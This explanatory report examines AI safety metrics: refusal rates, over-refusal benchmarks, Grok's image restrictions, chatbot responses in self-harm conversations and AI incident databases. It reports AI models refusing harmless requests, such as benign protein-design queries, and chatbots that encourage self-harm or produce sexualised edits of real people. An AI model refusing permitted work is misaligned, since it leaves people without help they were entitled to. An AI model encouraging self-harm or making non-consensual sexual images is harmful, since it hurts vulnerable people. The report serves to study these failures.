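An operator can also change how often a chatbot refuses without changing the model. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. The vaguest prompts only named a priority. Clearer ones explained when it applied, and the clearest added a default for uncertain cases. As the prompts became clearer, the models became steadily more willing to refuse, but average d-prime, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, hardly moved (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average values would answer about 20% of harmful requests instead of 25%, and refuse 5.8% of harmless ones instead of 4.6%. If every unrefused harmful request led to a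 harmful answer, a clearer prompt would cut the incident count by a fifth while hardly improving the model's judgement.

Results differed much more between models than between prompts, so an operator who wants better judgement would gain more by changing the model than the prompt. The evidence is weaker for the most advanced systems, because the researchers tested three of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

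### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models for safety by teaching them to judge a user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This suits openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and computer security. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced this approach with "safe completions" training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how car thieves operate. Under the new policy, the model can describe well-known methods in broad terms but can't provide instructions.

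In the first of two training stages, OpenAI trained the model on example answers from a reasoning model that had consulted the relevant safety policy. These examples taught it to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safer alternative.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Two grading models scored each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness, and OpenAI multiplied the scores:

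reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks a risky question, and take some invented scores. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that helps the user with a legitimate version of the task might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore can't earn a high reward by refusing everything. When no part of a request is safe to fulfil, it can still earn some reward by giving a clear explanation and a useful alternative.

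OpenAI tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers from each model to each prompt. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious and marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect safety score and the lowest possible helpfulness score.

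One comparison was between GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The other comparison was a controlled experiment with two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

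OpenAI rated the helpfulness of safe answers only, so each model's average covers a different set of answers. If an older model answers some dangerous requests in full and flatly refuses the rest, its full answers are excluded as unsafe, leaving only refusals that each score 1. Part of the newer model's apparent gain in helpfulness could come from this exclusion.

OpenAI's human evaluation avoids that problem. Three to five reviewers compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer or seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated the safety of each answer and chose the more helpful one, regardless of whether it was safe.

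| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers were a third less common with GPT-5 than with o3, and reviewers also found GPT-5 more helpful. In the move from Policy A to Policy B, by contrast, the company reduced harm by giving up a great deal of usefulness. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in design, data and general ability. In that experiment, the safety difference was only three points, which OpenAI describes as a match. The training clearly made the model more helpful without making it less safe overall, but it may account for only part of GPT-5's improvement over o3. OpenAI also ran these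 tests on its own products.

A count of unsafe answers doesn't separate minor lapses from dangerous ones, so OpenAI also graded how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Safe completions make refusal counts harder to interpret. Gupta and Tanwisuth do not count a safe overview or a clarifying question as a refusal. If a developer trained a model to give safe overviews instead of refusing, the model would refuse fewer harmful requests and its d-prime could fall, even though its answers were no more dangerous. The *ALTSTEER* method (2026) would distort the figures less, because it keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. For other systems, reviewers have to judge the content of the answers.

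### What Anthropic publishes about over-refusal

Anthropic tests its Claude models on both harmful and harmless requests and publishes the results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. In August 2025, it compared Claude Opus 4.1 with its predecessor on single requests.

| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.05% (± 0.07) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |

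Unsafe answers fell by 55%, and the increase in mistaken refusals was well within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. If these rates applied to the million requests in the earlier example, Opus 4.1 would give about 300 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 300 more harmless requests. That is about one extra mistaken refusal for each harmful answer avoided, compared with 137 for Policy B.

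Anthropic's 2026 results are more mixed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, claims "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model" and describes the model's performance on harmful requests as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in a set of cybersecurity-related coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. Whether Sonnet 5's judgement improved depends on the size of each change. A rise from 90% to 95% in correct refusals would be an improvement if mistaken refusals rose from 1% to 2%, but not if they rose to 15%.

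Over-refusal figures also depend on what the developer intends to block. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous uses) would continue to block some benign or borderline requests "out of an abundance of caution". These classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at its launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, if Anthropic deliberately blocked more topics, harmless requests on those topics would not count as false positives.

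The opposite happened with Opus 5. Anthropic allows it to search source code for security flaws but still blocks such searches in compiled programs. Refusing to search source code used to follow the policy and is now a mistake. As with Meta's relaxed rules on hateful conduct, rates from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

### What independent tests find

Early tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest, used harmless requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) varies the danger while keeping the task the same. It includes 47 sets of three protein-design requests: a benign one about an ordinary human protein, a borderline one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a dual-use one about a toxin or a protein from an organism under tighter controls. The researchers put every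 request to 19 models five times in May 2026. A separate set of 15 requests sought openly harmful help.

Their main measure, Youden's J, is the share of dual-use requests that a model refuses minus the share of benign ones. It is 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly and 0 for one that refuses both equally often. (On the same principle, Policy A would score 0.89 and Policy B 0.80.)

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | Youden's J |
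|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but it hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use requests. The two versions of Claude Opus are close to a real example of Policy A and Policy B. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there. Its higher overall refusal rate, 91% compared with 75%, might still look like an improvement in safety, but 21 of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 usually refused were benign.

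The result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was worse overall. The test covers one field where Anthropic may have good reasons to be cautious, and a harder set of dangerous requests might have revealed some benefit. The test also can't distinguish the model's refusals from those of any filters around it. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which the researchers think fits a few standard templates better than case-by-case reasoning. A user gets the same refusal either way, but if filters are responsible, Anthropic could change the refusal rate without retraining the model.

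The choice of harmless requests matters at least as much as the choice of dangerous ones. In its own test, Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless requests at 0.23%, whereas Weidener and colleagues found that the same model refused 32.9% of benign protein-design requests. Both figures can be right, but users such as biologists or holiday planners would learn little from a rate measured on requests unlike their own.

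Gemini's scores show a similar problem with the dangerous requests. It refused 17% of the dual-use requests but 96% of the openly harmful ones. Its J would be 0.92 instead of 0.13 if it were calculated with the openly harmful requests. The dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them all. Gemini partly complied with 64% of the dual-use requests, leaving out some content or adding warnings. Such an answer could be a sensible safe completion or could reveal dangerous information, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

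A system can also improve its judgement while making more of the mistakes that an incident count includes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents decline tasks they shouldn't carry out and complete those they should. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d-prime, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task, rose from 1.37 to 1.78, but the newer model was also more inclined to act. The published values imply that it declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 71%, and about 9% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 21%. Counting only the tasks it wrongly carried out would make GPT-5.5 look worse than GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's newer model also became more willing to act, but its judgement hardly changed, with d-prime going from 1.27 to 1.32.

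### Limits on Grok's image generation

A company can also reduce harmful output by letting fewer people use a feature, which lowers exposure just as pausing tests of AI agents does. In January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted image generation by its chatbot Grok after users of the social network X used it to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed.

On 9 January, the company limited image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. These features had been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without a subscription. On 14 January, X announced further restrictions, saying it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for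 paying users (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

The best-known count comes from Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, who found that Grok users on X generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one 24-hour period before the restrictions, according to The Washington Times (2026). WIRED's *X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem* reported that, after the first restriction, a public feed of Grok's images contained far fewer undressing images. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, told the magazine that the prompts and results were of the same kind, "just fewer than before". Paying users could still produce such images.

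Neither the magazine nor Bouchaud said how large the fall was. Oh's figure covers a single day of intense public attention, and numbers would probably have dropped somewhat from that peak even without any restriction. Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok entirely, which would have reduced the number of images without making Grok any less likely to produce them when asked.

Early checks raised doubts about the second step. On 15 January, the day after the announcement, The Washington Times found that free users could still edit images on X, and TechSpot (2026) noted reports that the block on revealing clothing didn't work. These checks came too soon to show how well the limits worked once xAI had time to fix them.

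The public count could fall for several reasons. Some people may have asked for an abusive image and been refused. Others may have made one in the Grok app, which doesn't post its images publicly, as TechSpot pointed out. Others may have stopped using the image tool because they didn't want to pay or had lost interest, and many of them would only have made harmless pictures. The following daily figures are invented.

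| | Before | Paywall on X | Paywall and block on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images made on X | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 220,000 |
| Sexualised images on X | 160,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Sexualised share of images on X | 16% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Sexualised images in the app | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| All sexualised images | 180,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |

Someone watching only the public feed would see sexualised images fall by 94%, from 160,000 to 10,000, but the fall across X and the app is 39%.

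In this example, the paywall removes 120,000 sexualised images a day from X. Half of them move to the app, where the public can't see them, and people stop making the other half. That does reduce harm, since 60,000 fewer people a day might appear in such an image. But the sexualised share of images on X stays at 16%, because the paywall reduces harmful and harmless use equally and doesn't change how Grok handles a request. If X made the feature free again, the images would probably return.

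The block does change how Grok responds, and the sexualised share on X falls to 4.5%. It stops 30,000 images a day on X, but people make 20,000 of them in the app instead, so it prevents only 10,000. To find the real figures, xAI would have to report how many images people make on X and in the app, and have reviewers check a random sample from each. It would also have to sample refused requests to see whether the block was stopping harmless edits too.

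The paywall also still let paying customers make the images that had caused the outcry, so having fewer people able to make them would be little comfort to a woman whose photograph a subscriber had edited. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective".

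## Chatbot conversations about self-harm

When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, usually only the company that runs it can see the conversation. The public therefore doesn't know how many of these conversations take place or how many bad responses chatbots give in them. Mengesha and colleagues have published what appears to be the only attempt to estimate both numbers for general-purpose chatbots. They conclude that the number of bad responses grew between 2024 and 2025 but the rate per conversation fell. The estimated fall in the rate depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models.

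### From a question to a category

The method starts with a monitoring question, which has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm the analyst counts) and the timeframe. Here, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the system encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the researchers compare 2024 with 2025.

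The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods. The framework ranks the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that NHTSA collects. Tier 2 combines partial sources and stand-ins for missing data. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result. The self-harm case rests mainly on Tier 2 evidence.

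The two trends together give a category.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

A case is unclassifiable if the evidence can't establish the direction of either trend, or if either trend is within about 5% of flat. The labels describe only the direction of each trend, so harm can grow in a mitigating case if exposure rises faster than the rate falls, and a receding case can still involve a great deal of harm.

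### Rebuilding the estimate

Mengesha and colleagues multiply three numbers for each week and add up the weeks:

undesired responses = weekly users × share with a relevant conversation × share of responses that are undesired

Weekly users rise from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The share of users with a relevant conversation stays at 0.15% throughout, based on a figure OpenAI published in October 2025. The undesired share starts at 60%, then drops to 20% and later to 8% as OpenAI's models change.

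The table below reconstructs the calculation. It assumes that weekly users grew steadily to 68 million by the end of 2024 and to 243 million by the end of 2025. It also assumes that the undesired share changed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 and when it updated the model on 3 October.

| | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
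| January to early August 2025 | 5.6 million | 60% | 3.4 million |
| Early August to 3 October 2025 | 2.2 million | 20% | 0.4 million |
| 3 October to end of December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.1 million | 34% | 4.1 million |

The published totals for 2025 are almost the same: about 12 million relevant conversations and 4 million undesired responses, a rate of 0.33. Exposure tripled and undesired responses rose by about 70%, so the rate fell by 45%, from 0.60 to 0.33. That makes the case mitigating. (The paper prints the ratio of the two trends as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which is upside down, but 0.55 is about right.)

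Because all four estimates (harm and exposure in each year) are uncertain, the researchers also run a simulation. They give each estimate a range of plausible values, draw from those ranges many times and classify each draw. 58.6% of the draws are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which exposure rose and the rate fell, because the method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" if the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. If each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, the method gives weights within about half a percentage point of the published ones. With those ranges, about 82% of the draws are mitigating before the adjustment, 14% are escalating and 4% are too flat to classify.

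The exposure estimate can also change the label. One passage in the paper, apparently from a version that estimated exposure from surveys, labels the same case "escalating".

### Why exposure cancels out

The method is meant to separate harm from exposure, but here the researchers had no independent count of harm. They calculated it from exposure, so dividing harm by exposure just returns the share they started with:

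rate = (exposure × undesired share) ÷ exposure = undesired share

If chatbots had twice as many users, or if 0.30% of users had relevant conversations instead of 0.15%, both harm and exposure would double, and the rate would still fall from 0.60 to 0.33. The user figures affect the rate only through the timing of user growth, because faster growth late in 2025 gives more weight to the months with the lowest undesired share.

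The simulation treats harm and exposure as independent, although an error in exposure would affect both. Accounting for this shared error, with the same factors of 2 and 1.5, would raise the mitigating weight to about 80%. The published weights therefore understate the confidence that the paper's assumptions support. They also don't account for the possibility that the undesired shares come from conversations unlike those most users have.

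Two of the three shares, the assumed 20% and 8%, are close to results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 77% of the time and the October version 91%, which leaves 23% and 9% undesired. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in real conversations about self-harm had fallen by 65%, but it didn't publish the share before or after.

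The 60% figure for earlier models has much weaker support. OpenAI's announcement gives no such share for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before GPT-5. It does report that clinicians who reviewed 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, which is a smaller reduction than the 87% implied by the assumed fall from 60% to 8%.

If the October model's share was 9%, a 52% reduction implies about 19% for GPT-4o. Replacing the assumed shares with 19%, 23% and 9% gives a rate of 0.19 in 2024 and 0.16 in 2025, a fall of about 14% instead of 45%. The simulation would then put about 79% of the weight on "unclassifiable". These alternative shares are also rough, because they combine clinicians' judgements with an automated grader's, but they show that the "mitigating" label depends on a starting value that nobody has published evidence for.

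An outside test also raises doubts about the first improvement, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses harmful (53%), compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o (43%), according to Futurism. Chance could produce a difference this large about 15% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that GPT-5 was worse. The group also counted as harmful some answers that OpenAI might defend as safe completions. For example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 offered to help "in a safe and creative way".

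### Different tests, different improvements

OpenAI has published several results for the same two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the October scores for specific categories, and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), also from OpenAI, gives the November scores. OpenAI calls two of its categories of self-harm content "intent" and "instructions".

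| OpenAI's test | Undesired, August model | Undesired, October model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, published in October | 23% | 9% | −61% |
| Intent, published in October | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Intent, published in November | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Instructions, published in October | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Instructions, published in November | 14.2% | 5.7% | −60% |

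The improvement on intent disappeared between October and November, while the improvement on instructions grew. OpenAI had warned that its newest tests might change, and these shifts in the results may come from different test conversations or a different grader. Four of the five comparisons favour the October model, so it probably handled difficult conversations better. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and the falling rate in the self-harm case depends on that size.

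OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic" (real use). The share of undesired responses in ordinary conversations is therefore probably much lower than 60% or even 20%. If the share was a tenth as high throughout, chatbots gave about 400,000 undesired responses in 2025 instead of 4 million, but the trend is the same.

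OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which can also exaggerate the trend. Suppose two models each respond badly in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the conversations the old model failed, the old model fails all of them and the new model fails about 10%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's selection was probably not this extreme, but any selection based on an old model's mistakes favours its successor.

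Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a bad response. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Averaging over many responses can still reveal a difference between two models, but changing the reviewers or their instructions could easily shift the result by several percentage points.

### What the annual totals hide

The paper's inputs imply that chatbots gave about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Although the weekly number was slightly lower at the end of this period than at the start, the annual total rose by about 70% from 2024 to 2025.

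In between, the reconstructed number rose to about 155,000 a week just before GPT-5's release, dropped to about 52,000 when the undesired share first changed, and fell to about 24,000 after the October update. It then rose slowly again as more people used chatbots. More than 80% of the undesired responses in 2025 came before GPT-5. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single period.

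The timing also means 2026 will look better than 2025 even if nothing has improved since October 2025. With 243 million weekly users, a relevant share of 0.15% and an undesired share of 8% all year, the 2026 total would be about 1.5 million, 62% below 2025, and the rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. Someone comparing the two years could credit a safety measure introduced in January 2026 with an improvement that had already happened.

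The final weekly number is also very sensitive to the assumed starting share. Users increased about sevenfold over the two years, so the undesired share had to fall by 86% to keep weekly undesired responses level. The fall assumed in the paper is 87%. If the share actually fell by 52%, as clinicians found between GPT-4o and the October model, there were about 3.4 times as many undesired responses a week in December 2025 as in January 2024.

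### What the incident database recorded

Mengesha and colleagues also looked for harm in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. They used a language model to decide which entries matched the monitoring question and estimate how many instances of harm each described.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harm count assigned to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
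| Estimated undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% lower |

Both entries for 2024 concern individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses. The other three are composite entries, each covering a general pattern instead of a single event, and they account for nearly all of the 2025 harm count.

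One composite is based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the Character.AI platform. Another is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users have conversations about self-harm. That number measures exposure, because it includes people whom ChatGPT answered well, but the method added it to the total for harm. The database would therefore have shown less harm if OpenAI had published nothing.

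Removing the composites leaves nine entries, and removing the safety tests as well leaves six. Even the rise from 2 to 12 is weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous. If exposure tripled and the rate stayed the same, each entry would be three times as likely to fall in 2025 as in 2024, and there would be about a 28% chance of at least 12 of the 14 entries falling in 2025. The researchers' software does not estimate a trend when either year has fewer than three matching entries. They use the database count only as a minimum for the true amount of harm, and a minimum of 10,014 has no practical effect on an estimate of 4 million.

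Many cases never become known to anyone who could report them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she had been discussing her distress with ChatGPT for months. Her family found out only later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop, which held a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) studied 185 accounts from people who believed chatbots had harmed someone's mental health. It relied on volunteers because no surveillance data existed.

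### What OpenAI's 0.15% measures

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The monitoring question concerns conversations in which people seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which neither figure measures. Someone can seek that support without planning suicide, so the true exposure is probably larger.

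The unit also differs, because OpenAI's percentage counts people, so a user who has ten relevant conversations in a week counts once. The estimate's "12 million conversations" are therefore 12 million cases in which a user had at least one such conversation during a week. The user total may be too high. The monitoring question covers only US users, and Mengesha and colleagues put the number of American adults online at about 249 million. If the 243 million weekly users are meant to be American, the figure probably double-counts people who use several chatbots.

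As with Meta's prevalence figures, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. It also warns that its estimates might change materially and that later figures might not be comparable.

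The main criticism from outside was that a single figure can't show a trend. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, called the publication a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI gave no rates from earlier months for comparison, according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. Platformer also welcomed the figures and hoped OpenAI would publish an update within a year showing whether its changes had made the harms less common. Without earlier figures, Mengesha and colleagues had to apply the October 2025 percentage to January 2024, although the users and their habits may have changed considerably between those dates.

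In August 2026, NPR was still using OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the share of users in crisis. It multiplied this by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. That estimate rises whenever ChatGPT gains users, even if the share has changed since OpenAI measured it.

One developer estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while a survey found that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that these estimates may not measure the same thing, because they use different definitions.

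### Newer results and real conversations

OpenAI's tests can give different results from its measurements of real use, as a later release showed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reported that the new model did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant in both kinds of test. In trials with real users, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The company said it would investigate the disparity.

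When OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 in trials with real users, it found no clear difference on self-harm, but it warned that the error bars were wide because undesired responses are so rare. The trials could have been too small to detect the weakness seen in tests, or the tests could have exaggerated a weakness that users rarely encounter. OpenAI could show more directly whether the share of undesired responses has changed by publishing the absolute share in random samples of relevant conversations from two periods.

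Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These are rates per response, but monitoring is concerned with the rate per conversation. If a conversation contains 20 responses and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one violation is 18%. At the earlier model's 14% per response, it is 95%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but a 1% failure rate per response can still mean a much higher rate per conversation.

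Conversation length matters because the people most at risk may talk to a chatbot for months. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. If users had longer conversations, the rate of harm per conversation could rise while the rate per response stayed the same.

Independent studies also suggest that OpenAI's shares may not apply to every chatbot. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several chatbots with simulated users in crisis, including a suicidal teenage girl. It found serious harm in 8% to 12% of trials with Claude and 10% to 23% with GPT-5.5. If people moved from one chatbot to another, the overall rate could change even if no company improved its model.

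Real conversations are harder to obtain, and those that researchers can study are seldom typical. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions. In response to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. By the monitoring question's definition, the chatbot failed in more than 40% of these replies. These users were in unusually serious trouble, so the result can't be used to estimate the average.

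In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Days later, Chakarian described a report that the chatbot's suicide safeguards for teenagers had not alerted parents (2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). A small number of parental alerts could therefore mean either that few teenagers were in danger or that the alerts weren't working.

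## Public databases of AI incidents, and an attempt to divide them by usage

Most chatbot conversations are private, so anyone tracking AI harm across many companies has to rely on what becomes public. Two collections try to cover every kind of AI. Editors at the AI Incident Database gather cases, largely from the news, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to sort cases. A newer project, the Loss of Control Observatory, searches social media for cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes.

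The incident totals in these databases have mostly risen. The reassuring figures come from dividing those totals by something that rose faster, such as the amount of AI news or the number of people using chatbots.

### How the AI Incident Database grows

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for cases. They group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

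Editors add entries at a much steadier pace. Atherton (2025), one of the editors, reports that the database logged incidents 1153 to 1253, a total of 101, between August and October 2025. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 for February to April 2026, numbered 1362 to 1470. The gap between the two batches leaves 108 for November to January. These similar totals seem to reflect a limit on editors' time more than how often AI goes wrong, although three quarters are too few to be sure. If there is such a limit, incidents could double without editors adding entries any faster.

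The entries also depend on where the editors look. In early 2026, Atherton searched news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. The largest category in that batch was scams using deepfakes and other synthetic media, with 22 entries, at least nine of them from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. One concerns a 2023 video that used the footballer Luka Modrić. If Atherton moves on to another region, the database will probably gain fewer entries about Balkan scams, even if just as many scams occur there.

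At least 22 of the 109 events added happened before 2026, including eight in 2024, one in 2023 and one in 2022. Of the first 25 entries in the batch, only eight describe events from February 2026, when the period began. Another eight are from January, seven from 2025 and two from 2024. A chart of entries by the date editors added them therefore mainly reflects the editors' work. A chart by event date is closer to what people want to know, but its most recent years are incomplete.

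### How reporting delay distorts yearly comparisons

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that uses the database, shows how much a year's count can grow after the year ends. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition reported 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which implies that the count for 2023 had grown to 149.

| Comparison | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
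|---|---|---|---|
| First count of each year | 123 | 233 | +89% |
| 2023 a year later, first count of 2024 | 149 | 233 | +56% |

The second comparison understates the growth because editors had an extra year to find incidents from 2023. If the first count for 2024 had also been 123, comparing it with the revised 2023 count of 149 would have shown a 17% fall, even with no change in the number of incidents or the editors' methods.

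The simplest remedy is to compare counts of the same age, such as each year's total as it stood the following spring. Analysts can also estimate how much a recent count will grow, as insurers do for losses that customers haven't yet reported. If the 2024 count grew by 21% in its first year, as the 2023 count did, it would reach about 282. This estimate is rough because it relies on one year's growth, and a search like Atherton's in the Balkans could easily change it. Even that count wouldn't be final, since editors were still adding events from 2024 more than a year after 2024 ended.

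### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related topics, about 1,000 a day, and uses a small language model to discard those that look irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. An incident involves actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

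The models then label each article about the event in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the summary suggests an incident but two of the three articles read like warnings of future harm, the monitor records a hazard. How journalists write about an event can therefore determine whether it counts as an incident. Finally, another model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

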